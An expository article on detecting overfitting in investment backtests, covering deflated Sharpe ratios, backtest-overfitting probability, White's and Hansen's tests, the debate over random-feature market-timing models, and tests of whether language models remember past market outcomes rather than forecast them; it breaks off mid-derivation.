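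| Share of the move that continues | After moves above 1 standard deviation | Above 2 | Above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.2% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| 15% | 96.3% | 46.6% | 5.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 84.9% | 6.5% |

The results in the right-hand column are no better than chance, even for the strongest signal. Moves above three standard deviations occur on only about 3 of the 1,008 test days. A strategy that makes its money in rare crises would probably fail this test too, even if its signal were genuine.

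### Three cases with real data

In the first case, a deep-learning model traded a fund that tracks the S&P 500. After 2015 its alpha over buying and holding was 0.39% a year (p = 0.93), which is no evidence of skill. The model traded more in volatile periods, on 88.7% of days compared with 69.4% in calm ones, which could look like an ability to recognise regimes. But on 30 simulated paths with volatility clustering and nothing to predict, the same process also traded more when volatility was high, on 79.1% of days compared with 68.9%. This happens because volatile inputs push the model's score past the fixed trading threshold more often.

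The second case tests whether gross profits vanish after adjustment for known factors, and here they largely survived. A ridge regression chose among 25 portfolios sorted by company size and book-to-market ratio, buying the three with the highest forecasts and shorting the three with the lowest. From 1991 to 2025, its return had a t-statistic of 3.15 before adjustment, and its alpha against the market, size and value factors had a t-statistic of 2.71. Momentum was not among the factors, so it may explain some of the remaining alpha.

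In the third case, a model forecasts volatility, which is predictable. Its $R^2$ was 0.212 with random folds and 0.211 in a walk-forward test, so the choice of split hardly mattered. A simpler linear model scored higher, at 0.238.

Only the first of these cases reports placebo runs, and 30 paths are too few to estimate a threshold that chance results should exceed only 1% of the time. The cases illustrate possible faults but do not show how common those faults are.

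### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Rerunning a whole research process takes time, and is impossible if part of the process relied on a person's judgement. The alternative is to correct the result for the size of the search. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by the number of tests and converts the adjusted p-value back into a Sharpe ratio. Harvey (2013) calls the reduction in the Sharpe ratio a haircut. With 100 tests and ten years of data, a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 falls to about 1.17, a ratio of 1 falls to 0.45, and a ratio of 0.75 falls to zero. Strong results lose proportionally less because luck is less likely to produce them.

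Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, also correct for returns that do not follow a normal distribution. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) gives the formula in full:

$$DSR = \Phi\left(\frac{(\widehat{SR}-SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma_3\widehat{SR}+\frac{\gamma_4-1}{4}\widehat{SR}^2}}\right)$$

$$SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{Ne}\right)\right]$$

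Here $\widehat{SR}$ is the Sharpe ratio per period over $T$ periods, $\gamma_3$ is the skewness of the returns, and $\gamma_4$ is their kurtosis, which measures how often extreme returns occur. $V$ is the variance of the Sharpe ratio estimates, $N$ is the number of trials, and $\gamma$ is about 0.577. $SR_0$ is the hurdle, the Sharpe ratio that the best of $N$ independent strategies without skill would reach on average.

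A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 over 120 months and normally distributed returns has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.289 and a $\sqrt{V}$ of 0.094. For 100 trials, the term in brackets is 2.53, so the hurdle is 0.237 a month, or 0.82 a year.

| Trials assumed | Annual hurdle | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0 | 99.9% |
| 3.9 | 0.34 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.82 | 71% |

If the strategy is the best of 100 with a correlation of 0.5, the deflated ratio would be about 91%, because the best of 100 such strategies averages an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.57. That is the right hurdle, and it falls between the one set by the effective number of trials and the one set by the full count. A researcher could still defend either of the last two rows. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) uses the effective number, and *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets*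 (2019) groups similar strategies into clusters and counts the clusters.

The deflated Sharpe ratio is also easy to misread. It is one minus the p-value of a test against the hurdle, whereas the chance that a strategy is genuine depends as well on how common genuine strategies are among those people try. The South African study misreads a deflated Sharpe ratio of 40% as a 40% chance that the true Sharpe ratio is above zero.

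Short records make the hurdle very high. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* logged 545 trials and had only 139 test days, which put the hurdle at 0.26 a day, or more than 4 a year. None of its strategies came close to that, but almost no strategy would have, even with a genuine signal.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, ask how often the strategy that looks best on one part of the data falls below the median on the rest. Their method needs the returns of every strategy tried, over the same dates:

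1. Cut the record into 16 consecutive blocks.
2. Choose 8 blocks as the in-sample half and use the other 8 as the test half. There are 12,870 ways to do this.
3. For each choice, find the strategy with the highest in-sample Sharpe ratio and note its rank in the test half.
4. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of choices in which that strategy ranks below the median.

"The Probability of Backtest Overfitting" simulated 1,000 days of a random walk and searched 8,800 monthly trading rules, which differed in entry day, holding period, stop-loss and direction. The best rule had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.27. The probability of overfitting was 55%, close to the 50% expected if past performance carried no information. The paper then added a small upward drift to the first five days of each month and repeated the search. The best rule's Sharpe ratio was only slightly higher, at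 1.54, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%.

Bailey and colleagues present the second result as a valid backtest, but they also mention a customary rule of rejecting anything above 5%, which would reject their own genuine effect. The probability also depends on which other strategies are in the list. If all the strategies are equally good, the winner's rank is random, so the probability is high even though every strategy makes money. A researcher can lower the probability by leaving out failures or by adding strategies that are certain to fail.

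*Research uncovers new sources of financial model risk*, an article on Risk.net, stresses that the measure evaluates the selection process, not any single strategy. It also reports a study of 90 forecasting models in which the very best in-sample performers showed no significant persistence out of sample. Overfitting could explain this, but Eduard Baitinger, who co-wrote the study, believes investors adopt the most profitable models until the profit disappears.

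### White's Reality Check and Hansen's test

White's Reality Check, published in 2000, tests whether the best strategy really beats a benchmark, given all the strategies examined. Write $\bar d_k$ for the average amount by which strategy $k$ beat the benchmark over $T$ months. The test statistic is

$$V = \max_k \sqrt{T}\,\bar d_k$$

To find out how large $V$ could get by luck, the tester draws blocks of months at random, with replacement, until there is a new record of the same length. The same months apply to all strategies, which preserves their correlations without anyone having to estimate an effective number of trials. In each new record the tester calculates

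$$V^* = \max_k \sqrt{T}\,(\bar d_k^* - \bar d_k)$$

where subtracting $\bar d_k$ removes each strategy's original advantage. The p-value is the share of records in which $V^*$ is at least as large as $V$.

Suppose the best of 20 independent strategies beat the benchmark by an average of 0.9% a month over 120 months, and each strategy's monthly difference from the benchmark has a standard deviation of 4%. Then $V$ is 9.86%, or 2.46 standard deviations. If none of the 20 strategies had skill, the chance that at least one would do this well is about 13%.

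Now suppose that 15 of the 20 strategies trailed the benchmark by 2% a month. White's method still treats them as if they had matched it, so they raise the return that the best strategy needs to be significant. Hansen's 2005 test prevents this by leaving clearly inferior strategies at their poor averages in the simulated records, so they almost never come out best. Only five strategies then compete, and the p-value drops to 3.4%. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) describes the change as re-centring the null distribution, which gives the test more power. Hansen's test also divides each average by its standard error, so that a very volatile strategy does not dominate the maximum.

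### Why nobody knows the number of trials

The haircut and the deflated Sharpe ratio need the number of trials. The other corrections need the full return series of each trial, which is harder to supply because a failed trial can be counted even if nobody saved its returns. *Machine Learning*, a paper from the fund manager AQR, argues that researchers should disclose the results they discarded. Hardly anyone has a complete list, though. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) points out that it is hard to know which of an analyst's looks at the data count as tests. Someone who glances at a chart and drops an idea has run a test. When a researcher starts from a published predictor, the trials also include the failed attempts of everyone who searched the same data before.

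Automated search can log every trial, but researchers must still decide which trials to count. Most of the trials that *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* recorded produced scores other than Sharpe ratios, such as the loss a model reached in training. The log grew to 1,620 trials after further exploration. Each new trial may also depend on the results of earlier ones, which would violate the assumption that trials are independent. Bailey and colleagues recommend counting only the final result of each guided search, but this leaves out the intermediate steps, where the fitting to noise occurs.

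In the falsification audit's simulations, the effective number of trials badly understated the risk of false findings. Boosted trees with 400 combinations of settings produced forecasts so similar that they counted as only 2.9 trials. The best absolute t-statistic still averaged 2.56 on white noise, and 88.2% of winners looked significant in-sample. The count reflects how similar the forecasts are, not how closely each model has already fitted the data. Trading rules make it even less reliable. By the same formula, a thousand forecasts with a correlation of 0.9 were equivalent to 1.2 trials, but strategies that traded only on the extreme forecasts were equivalent to 3.3, because they traded on different days.

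Every rerun of a placebo test repeats the whole search, so there is no need to count how many strategies the search tried. A fully automated process is therefore fairly easy to test with simulated data, even though its results are hard to correct with a formula.

### What passes untouched

Passing the audit shows only that a process does not report false profits in those simulated markets. The audit can expose a coding error that gives the model tomorrow's price, but it cannot find a leak in the real data, such as revised accounts or missing bankrupt companies, because the simulated data has neither. A tester can keep more of the real data's features by altering that data instead of simulating it. Corrections for multiple testing have a similar limitation. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* notes that a strategy can pass all of them and still show materially different Sharpe ratios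 in different backtesting programs.

Researchers can also overfit to the audit by adjusting a process until it passes. To prevent this, the auditor can publish one set of simulation settings for development and keep another secret for the final test.

A shortcut that worked throughout the real data passes every test in this group. In the simulated markets, no sector has a lasting lead, so a process that would learn to buy technology shares finds nothing and passes. On real data from a decade when technology led, the same process earns a high return in-sample and only slightly less in the walk-forward test. There is no search to correct for if this was the first strategy the researcher tried, and even if it was one of hundreds, it ranks near the top in almost every split. Bailey and colleagues warn that their measure accounts for a structural break only if the break is in the dataset, and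 here the break comes later.

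## A market-timing model tested on altered data

A researcher can test whether a model that profits on real data has learned what its builders think it has by altering one property of that data, such as whether market rises tend to follow earlier rises, and checking whether the model responds as it should. Researchers did this with a much-debated model that forecasts the US stock market and had done well in a walk-forward test covering about ninety years. The results on altered data suggest that the model learned almost nothing from its training returns.

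### Twelve thousand features, twelve months of data

Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024) claimed in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that simple models severely understate how predictable the market is, and that models with more parameters than observations do better. Kelly's slides, *The Virtue of Complexity* (2025), describe the design, which uses monthly market returns from 1926 to 2020 and 15 predictors. Fourteen of these are standard, such as inflation, the Treasury-bill rate and the ratio of dividends to prices, and the other is the market's latest monthly return.

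The researchers turn these 15 numbers, written $x_t$, into as many as 12,000 random Fourier features:

$$\sin(\gamma\,\omega_i'x_t) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(\gamma\,\omega_i'x_t)$$

Each $\omega_i$ is a list of 15 random numbers, so each feature is a wavy function of a random mixture of the predictors. Every month the model regresses the latest 12 returns on the features, forecasts the next return, and takes a position in the market proportional to the forecast. A forecast of 2% means investing 2% of the capital, and a negative forecast means selling short.

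With 12,000 coefficients and 12 observations, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training returns exactly. Kelly argues that the forecasts need not be as disastrous as statisticians would traditionally expect, because the regression picks the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. If one feature equals 1 and the return is 2%, the coefficient must be 2. With four such features, coefficients of 0.5 fit equally well, and the sum of squares drops from 4 to 1. Extra features therefore make the forecasts less erratic, and they also let the model approximate more complicated relations. The worst case is about 12 features, where only one exact fit exists and its coefficients can be enormous. A ridge penalty can shrink the coefficients further. Without one, the method is called ridgeless regression.

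The most complex models had an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4, and their alpha over buying and holding the market had a t-statistic of 2.9. *Can Machines Time Markets?* (2024), published by AQR, the fund manager where Kelly works, repeated the claim that complex models perform better out of sample. At least six papers had challenged the finding by August 2025, according to Brown's newspaper column *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans* (2025).

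### How the forecast turns into momentum

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, worked out what the ridgeless regression does with its 12 months of data. Let $r$ be the list of 12 training returns, $Z$ the table of features with one row per training month, and $z_t$ today's features. The smallest coefficients that fit exactly are $Z'(ZZ')^{-1}r$, so the forecast is

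$$\hat r_{t+1} = z_t'Z'(ZZ')^{-1}\,r = w_t'\,r$$

The forecast is a weighted sum of the last 12 returns, and the weights $w_t$ depend only on the features. This does not by itself prove that the model learns nothing, because an ordinary regression forecast is also a weighted sum of past returns with weights that depend only on the predictors. Whether the model learns anything depends on which months get the weight.

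The term $z_t'Z'$ multiplies today's features by those of each training month. With thousands of random features, suitably scaled, each product comes very close to a simple measure of similarity between the original predictors:

$$k(x_t, x_s) = \exp\left(-\tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}\,\lVert x_t - x_s\rVert^2\right), \qquad \gamma = 2$$

The similarity is 1 if the predictors in months $t$ and $s$ are identical, and approaches 0 as the difference between them grows. Calculating it does not require the 12,000 features.

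Most of the predictors change slowly. Within a single year, the month with a dividend-price ratio closest to today's is usually the latest one. To see the effect on the weights, take a training window of only two months and suppose that the squared distance between predictors grows by $d$ for each month between them. Neighbouring months then have a similarity of $a = e^{-2d}$, months two apart have a similarity of $a^2$, and the weights are

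$$w = (a,\; a^2)\begin{pmatrix}1 & a\\ a & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = (a,\; 0)$$

The latest return gets all the weight. If $d = 0.25$, the forecast is 0.61 times last month's return. If the predictors move twice as far each month, $d$ rises to 1 and the forecast is 0.14 times last month's return. The forecast still has the same sign, but the position is less than a quarter as large.

The real model also gives weight to older months, though the latest return gets the most on average. One reason is that Malamud and colleagues divide each feature by its standard deviation within the training window, so the similarity formula no longer applies exactly. Nagel found that after a small correction, which adds the same amount to all 12 similarities, the formula's forecasts have a correlation of 0.93 with the model's.

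The model therefore tends to buy after the market has risen and sell after it has fallen, with larger positions when the predictors have been less volatile. This is a momentum strategy scaled by volatility. With decades of training data, the same regression could find earlier periods with similar economic conditions and average the returns that followed, but 12 months of data contain little besides the recent past.

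### Imitating the model with a short formula

If Nagel's derivation is right, a rule with no features at all should behave much like the model. His rule is

$$\hat r_{t+1} = \frac{0.05}{\hat\sigma^2_x}\sum_{k=0}^{11}\frac{12-k}{78}\,r_{t-k}$$

where $\hat\sigma^2_x$ is the average variance of the 15 predictors over the past 12 months. The latest return gets a weight of 12/78, the one before it 11/78, and so on down to 1/78. The number 0.05 only sets the size of the positions.

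Nagel ran the random-feature model on the original data and on two altered versions. The information ratio in the table is alpha divided by the standard deviation of the return that the market does not explain. In the last column, the regression includes the imitation rule's return as a second factor.

| Data | Information ratio | t-statistic of alpha | t-statistic after allowing for the imitation rule |
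|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.255 | 2.42 | 0.95 |
| Returns altered to reverse | −0.193 | −1.84 | −0.63 |
| Predictors scrambled | 0.228 | 2.16 | 0.81 |

The t-statistic of 2.42 is lower than the published one because Nagel did not divide returns by their recent volatility, a step that can create a little predictability by itself. He matched the published result for the ridgeless model when he included that step.

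On the original data, allowing for the imitation rule cut the model's alpha from 0.034% to 0.012% a year. Both figures are tiny because the positions are usually only a few per cent of the capital. Larger positions would increase profit and risk in the same proportion. The remaining alpha is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.013% to 0.037%, so this regression alone cannot rule out that the model adds something of its own. However, the model and the rule took similar positions over time, and made and lost money in the same periods.

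The model's defenders object to the choice of rule. Malamud and colleagues had already compared their model with an ordinary 12-month momentum strategy, which did not explain its performance. Kelly and Malamud (2025) replied to the critics at length in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues) reports one of their arguments, that Nagel's rule is a poor benchmark because he derived it from the model's results and no investor was using it beforehand.

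That is a reasonable defence of the claim that a complex model can find a profitable strategy nobody had thought of. It is less relevant to whether the model learned the strategy from its training returns. A critic who tried hundreds of rules could probably find one that matched the model by luck, but Nagel derived the form of his rule from the regression formula.

### Returns altered to reverse

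For the first alteration, Nagel added an artificial component to the market's returns:

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \xi_t - 0.2\,\xi_{t-1} - 0.2\,\xi_{t-2}$$

The $\xi$ are independent random draws with a standard deviation of 10%. If the draw for March is +10%, it raises the March return by 10 percentage points and lowers the April and May returns by 2 points each. Rises now tend to come before falls, so a strategy that buys after rises should lose money. With weights of $w_1$ and $w_2$ on the two latest returns, the artificial component changes the average monthly profit by

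$$-0.0016\,w_1 - 0.0020\,w_2$$

which is negative whenever both weights are positive.

A model that had learned the new pattern would bet against recent returns, and one that had learned nothing should roughly break even. The random-feature model kept buying after rises, and its information ratio fell from 0.255 to −0.193.

Failing to profit does not by itself count against the model, because no method could reliably detect the reversals in a 12-month window. The artificial component has autocorrelations of −0.15 at one month and −0.19 at two, whereas an autocorrelation estimated from 12 months has a standard error of about 0.29. But the same limit applies to detecting momentum in the original data, which the model must have done if the learning explanation is right. Nagel points out that anyone who believes the model learned momentum there must explain why it learned the wrong pattern here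 instead of finding nothing. The loss is not quite significant, with a t-statistic of −1.84, so the test is most convincing when combined with the formula for the weights.

### Scrambled predictors

The second alteration keeps the real returns and changes the predictors. For each one, Nagel fitted the equation

$$x_t = \phi_0 + \phi_1 x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of this month's value that last month's does not explain. He then flipped the sign of each $\varepsilon_t$ with a probability of one half and rebuilt the series. If inflation rose unexpectedly by 0.3 points in some month, the scrambled series contains either an unexpected rise or an unexpected fall of 0.3 points in that month. He repeated this 1,000 times with new random signs.

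The scrambled predictors move as slowly as the real ones, and their large surprises come in the same months, but the sign of each surprise is random. If high inflation came before low returns in the real data, that pattern disappears from the scrambled data because the positive and negative signs cancel on average. Signals that depend on the product of two different predictors' surprises disappear for the same reason.

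A model that relied on the direction of these predictors should have lost most of its profit. The tested model's information ratio fell only slightly, from 0.255 to 0.228.

Kelly and Malamud had run their own placebo test and got a different result. Their artificial predictors were also as persistent as the real ones, but they drew the surprises from a normal distribution with constant variance. The model did not succeed with these predictors, which suggests that the real ones contain something useful and that persistence alone cannot explain the profit. Nagel objects that constant variance removes the calm and turbulent periods that the model needs to vary the size of its positions.

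Both results can be right. The model plausibly depends on persistent predictors and their real pattern of volatility, but not on their real direction. Guo and colleagues report that Kelly and Malamud also consider strategies that use predictor volatility the more accurate economic summary of their model. Nagel accepts that scrambling leaves any information in volatility intact and that a nonlinear model could in principle use it.

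Predictor volatility might therefore be a genuine signal, because it may pay to hold more shares when economic conditions are calm. But the model's weights do not depend on returns, so it would make smaller bets in turbulent months even if such months had always been profitable. Malamud and colleagues claim that the model "learns to divest leading up to recessions". Nagel instead thinks it held less of the market before recessions because its predictors had become more volatile.

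### The average of the last twelve returns

Guo and colleagues offer a simpler explanation: Malamud and colleagues left the intercept out of their regression. A regression normally includes an intercept so that it can forecast the average return when the predictors contain no information. Kelly and Malamud defend leaving it out by saying that the average monthly return, 0.007, is close to zero. Guo and colleagues reply that the regression uses returns divided by their recent volatility, and that these scaled returns average 0.16, with a t-statistic of 5.

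With an intercept, the forecast is

$$\hat r_{t+1} = \bar r + (s_t - \bar s)'\hat\beta$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the 12 training returns, $s_t$ contains today's features and $\bar s$ their averages over the training months. A stronger ridge penalty shrinks $\hat\beta$, until only $\bar r$ remains. Guo and colleagues prove that if the features have no predictive power, the best penalty is infinite. When they let the model choose its own penalty from recent data, it chose the largest available one in 48% of months.

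If the model has no intercept, its features can act as one. For example, if a feature stays near 0.8 for all 12 months, a coefficient of $b$ adds about $0.8b$ to every forecast. Centring the features, or subtracting their training averages, prevents this. The table shows results for 1931 to 2020 with the ridge penalty that gave the highest Sharpe ratio in the original study.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio | t-statistic of alpha | t-statistic after allowing for the 12-month average |
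|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold the market | 0.51 | – | – |
| Forecast the average of the last 12 returns | 0.43 | 2.70 | – |
| Random features with an intercept | 0.45 | 2.91 | 1.16 |
| Random features without an intercept, as published | 0.46 | 3.02 | 1.81 |
| Random features without an intercept, centred | 0.12 | 1.15 | 1.14 |

Centring removed most of the performance, so the published model seems to have relied heavily on uncentred features. The 12-month average explains the version with an intercept almost completely, since the two strategies' returns have a correlation of 0.97. It explains the published version less well, since the correlation is 0.50 and the remaining alpha has a t-statistic of 1.81, just below the usual threshold for significance.

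In another test, Guo and colleagues kept the returns in place but replaced each month's training features with a block from a randomly chosen part of the record. The regression might then fit returns from the 1950s to economic conditions from the 1990s. Over 100 repetitions, their version of the model with an intercept had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.43, the same as with the correct features. The t-statistic of alpha averaged 2.88, compared with 2.82 for the correct features. The alpha was therefore no evidence that the predictors helped, even though it would normally count as highly significant.

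Elmore and Strauss (2025) also found a correlation of 97.5% between the 12-month average return and forecasts from random features with a large penalty. A large penalty pushes the forecasts of any regression with an intercept towards the average, so the correlation confirms the mechanism but adds little evidence about whether the predictors are useless.

Nagel and Guo and colleagues disagree less than they appear to. A strategy that invests in proportion to the average of the last 12 returns is a momentum strategy with equal weights and no adjustment for volatility. Both papers trace the profit to a pattern in market returns, and both find that it came mostly from the early decades, which a single walk-forward result for the whole record would not show. From 1931 to 1974, the 12-month average strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.52, compared with 0.46 for the market. From 1975 to 2020, its ratio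 was 0.35, compared with 0.56 for the market, and its alpha was no longer significant. Nagel's imitation rule had no alpha in the later period.

### Whether more data would help

Kelly and Malamud maintain that the criticisms "ultimately have little bearing on the theoretical arguments or empirical findings" of the original paper. They distinguish nominal complexity, the number of parameters, from effective complexity. This distinction matters for another criticism, by Buncic, who found that the advantage of large models disappears if researchers average the forecasts from many random draws of the features before measuring performance. Kelly and Malamud answer that an average of many small models is effectively one large model. A thousand models with ten different features each together use 10,000 features, so Buncic's result is compatible with a benefit from complexity.

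Nagel's claim is limited to this model and its short training window, and he does not deny that complex models can forecast returns. He notes that, in the theory of Malamud and colleagues, a strategy with ten features per observation achieves about one seventh of the Sharpe ratio available to someone who knows the true relation. If the same fraction applied to the real strategy, which has a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, someone who knew the true relation could achieve a Sharpe ratio of 2.8 by timing a single index, which is hard to believe.

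A related study uses random features to rank individual shares, and its evidence for learning is better. Nagel expects that model, when trained on 12 months of data, to behave partly like a momentum strategy too, because the closest match for a company is usually the same company a few months earlier. With 360 months, the model can compare each company with many others over several decades. The Sharpe ratio was substantially higher with the longer window, which Nagel takes as a sign that the model found meaningful patterns. The market-timing model, by contrast, did better with 12 months than with longer windows. Short windows could also do better if the relation between predictors and returns changes over time, so this comparison is suggestive but not decisive.

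*Is sophistication a panacea?* (Laguerre, 2026) analyzes mathematically when random-feature models forecast returns more accurately than a constant forecast of zero. They never do if the ridge penalty is below a certain level, however strong the signal. Beating the zero forecast requires a stronger signal if the relation between predictors and returns changes after training. If the signal only weakens after training, the resulting distortion in the model's relative error grows with the number of features.

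These results concern squared forecast errors, while Malamud and colleagues claim a higher Sharpe ratio. A strategy with inaccurate forecasts can still make money if it gets the direction right often enough. Laguerre does not reject the method, and reports that with a large enough penalty, portfolios built on the method's forecasts added substantial value over a short-term reversal strategy.

A later paper by Chen, Kelly and Malamud defends complex models in a different way. As Bryzgalova (2026), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, summarises it, a model's out-of-sample $R^2$ understates how predictable returns really are, because part of the true predictability is lost to overfitting. If $L$ measures that loss, the highest possible $R^2$ satisfies

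$$R^2_{*} \geq \frac{R^2_{oos} + L}{1 + L}$$

With a measured $R^2$ of −1% and an $L$ of 5%, the best possible model would have an $R^2$ of at least 3.8%. If the bound holds, it is a good reason not to conclude from one failed model that markets are unpredictable. But it does not show whether a particular profitable model has learned the relation that makes markets predictable.

### Designing a fair alteration

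The same approach can test other investment models. As with a test in another regime, the researcher should name the supposed signal and the simpler rule in advance, along with what each predicts. The test itself then has three steps:

1. Alter the data so that the signal and the simpler rule lead to different trades or different profits.
2. Repeat the whole training process on the altered data many times, with new random draws each time.
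3. Compare the results with those from the original data, and with those of the simpler rule on the same altered data.

Retraining matters because the aim is to find out what the training process learns from data. Altering a trained model's inputs instead would show which features that model uses.

An alteration is fair only if a competent method could learn the new pattern from the available data. The tester can check this by including a method that should succeed. In Nagel's reversed returns, for example, an autocorrelation estimated from 90 years of data would have a standard error of about 0.03, so a simple regression on past returns over the full record should detect the reversals. If that regression failed, the tester could conclude nothing about the random-feature model from the test.

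The alteration should also leave unrelated properties unchanged. Kelly and Malamud's placebo changed both the direction of the predictors and their volatility, so it could not show which of the two the model needed. Nagel's version changed only the direction. To test whether volatility itself matters, a tester could keep the direction of every surprise and shuffle the sizes.

Altering data can also make it inconsistent. If the market falls an extra 10% in a month, its dividend-price ratio should be higher afterwards, but Nagel changed the returns without recalculating the ratios that depend on prices. This probably matters little for his conclusion, since the model weights recent months most heavily whenever its predictors move slowly. But if a model is trained to notice when shares are cheap, the mismatch could destroy the signal being tested, and the model could then fail even if it had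 learned that signal.

A researcher who suspects that a model merely buys technology shares needs to alter the data differently. They can subtract the industry's average return each month from each share's return, recalculate any inputs that use past returns, and retrain the model. The average technology share then earns exactly zero every month, so buying the whole sector makes no profit. A model that profits from investors' slow reactions to earnings news should keep much of its profit, because that news also makes returns differ between companies in the same industry.

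## Whether a language model is forecasting or remembering

A large language model was probably trained on text that describes what happened during the backtest, and researchers cannot easily retrain it on altered data. Suppose a model trained in 2024 is given a 2020 headline about a company and calls it good news for the share price. The model may have inferred this from the headline or learned from later articles that the price rose, and its answer would be the same either way.

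A remembered outcome is a leak that also works like a shortcut, because recall succeeds on every past date the training text covers, including dates the researcher holds out, but fails after the training cut-off, the date the training data end.

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) deliberately created this shortcut in two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, by giving them extra training on data about the 30 Dow Jones companies from 2020 to 2022. On the first half of 2022, which fell within that period, accuracy rose from 51.6% to 72.2% for Qwen and from 54.7% to 76.5% for Llama. On data that neither model had seen, accuracy fell by 21.5% for Qwen and 18.1% for Llama, relative to its level before the extra training. A backtest on early 2022 would therefore have favoured the versions that had become worse at forecasting.

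### Asking a model what happened

Researchers can test a language model's memory by asking it about the past without supplying any news. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) asked for historical values such as the closing level of the S&P 500. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o came within 1% of the correct values for dates inside its training period and did much worse for later ones. *The Memorization Problem* also argues that nobody can infer forecasting ability from accuracy on remembered dates, because a skilled forecaster and a model that only remembers could give the same answers.

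*Profit Mirage* tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok 3 on 2,000 questions about January 2022 to June 2023. Average scores ranged from 85.4% on share prices to 92.9% on how shares reacted to events. An answer within 1% of the actual price earned a full point, and one within 3% earned half a point.

Remembering share prices to within 1% does not necessarily help a model with a one-day trade, because the profit depends on the difference between two closing prices. If each price has an independent error of 1%, the difference has an error of about 1.4%, similar in size to an ordinary daily move. The same error hardly matters over a year in which the share doubles. Memory of price levels should therefore distort backtests with long holding periods more than those with daily trades, unless the model also remembers what happened on individual days.

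A recall question should ask for whatever the strategy trades on. *MemTrial* (2026) describes such a check for an agent that divides money between asset classes. The researchers gave the language models only a date and asked for each asset class's return over the next 20 trading days, which is how long the agent holds its positions. They asked three times for each of 129 monthly decision dates. This check and one other cost $3.87 in total.

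Remembered returns can also serve as a benchmark. As one of four memory tests, *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) builds a currency portfolio using only the past returns the model recalls, then controls for that portfolio when evaluating the model's forecasts. Performance that the portfolio does not explain is more likely to come from forecasting, though it could still come from memories that the test's questions did not bring out.

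### Measuring recall for each company and date

A model that remembers an outcome may not use that memory when it reads the news. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, designed a test for whether it does. They used 91,357 Bloomberg headlines about 1,587 US companies from 2012 to 2023, and Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with a training cut-off in December 2023. The test has four steps:

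1. Show the model a headline and ask whether the news is good, neutral or bad for the share price. Score the answer as +1, 0 or −1.
2. In a separate prompt, give only the company's name, its ticker and the date of the next trading day. Ask whether the share closed up or down, and allow "unknown" as an answer.
3. Read off the probabilities that the model assigns to the three possible answers. The lookahead propensity is $LAP = P_{up} + P_{down}$.
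4. Regress the next day's return on the forecast, the lookahead propensity and the product of the two.

Kodak is their most striking example. On 28 July 2020 the company announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its share price rose by as much as 318%. Given only the company's name, its ticker and the date 29 July, the model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". It also classified the original headline as good news, but that is weaker evidence of memory, since a reader who didn't remember the event would probably have done the same.

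Lookahead propensity averaged 0.41 across the sample. On 42% of company-days, nearly all the probability went to "unknown", and on 23% the propensity was at least 0.95. It stayed below 0.0001 for dates in 2024. This sudden fall right after the cut-off is good evidence that the measure reflects what was in the training text.

The recalled direction, $P_{up} - P_{down}$, predicted returns even though the model was given no news. The coefficient was 0.264 with a t-statistic of 3.53, so a share with $P_{up} = 1$ returned about 0.53 percentage points more than one with $P_{down} = 1$. Perfect memory would give a coefficient roughly equal to the average size of a daily move, which was at least 0.85% in this sample. Many of the confident answers must therefore have been wrong. Lookahead propensity measures how readily the model answers, so it overstates how much the model remembers.

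The main regression is

$$r_{i,t+1} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \varphi F_{i,t} + \eta\,LAP_{i,t+1} + \delta\,(F_{i,t} \times LAP_{i,t+1}) + u_{i,t+1}$$

where $F$ is the forecast from the headline, and $\alpha_i$ and $\lambda_t$ remove each company's average return and each day's average return. The estimates were $\varphi = 0.141$ and $\delta = 0.162$, the latter with a t-statistic of 3.64. Moving from a neutral to a good forecast therefore went with a return 0.14 points higher when the model had no recall of the day, and 0.30 points higher when it was certain of the direction. An increase of one standard deviation in lookahead propensity strengthened the forecast's effect by 0.067 points, about 32% of the 0.21 points that the forecast was worth by itself.

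Gao and colleagues also tested whether the model's confidence in its reading of the headline could explain this result. When they added that confidence to the regression, $\delta$ was almost unchanged at 0.163.

They repeated the test on 106,994 earnings-call transcripts, from which the model forecast how much companies would invest two quarters later. The interaction was again positive, with a t-statistic of 2.01, and an increase of one standard deviation in lookahead propensity strengthened the forecast by about 12%. The 12% overstates the role of memory, because the average propensity in this task was only 0.028. At that average, the interaction contributes 0.512 × 0.028 = 0.014 points to an effect of about 0.55, or less than 3%. The same calculation for headlines gives about a third.

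### Why only a positive result counts

Gao and colleagues derive the test from a simple model of a contaminated forecast:

$$F = \mu(X) + \gamma L\,\varepsilon$$

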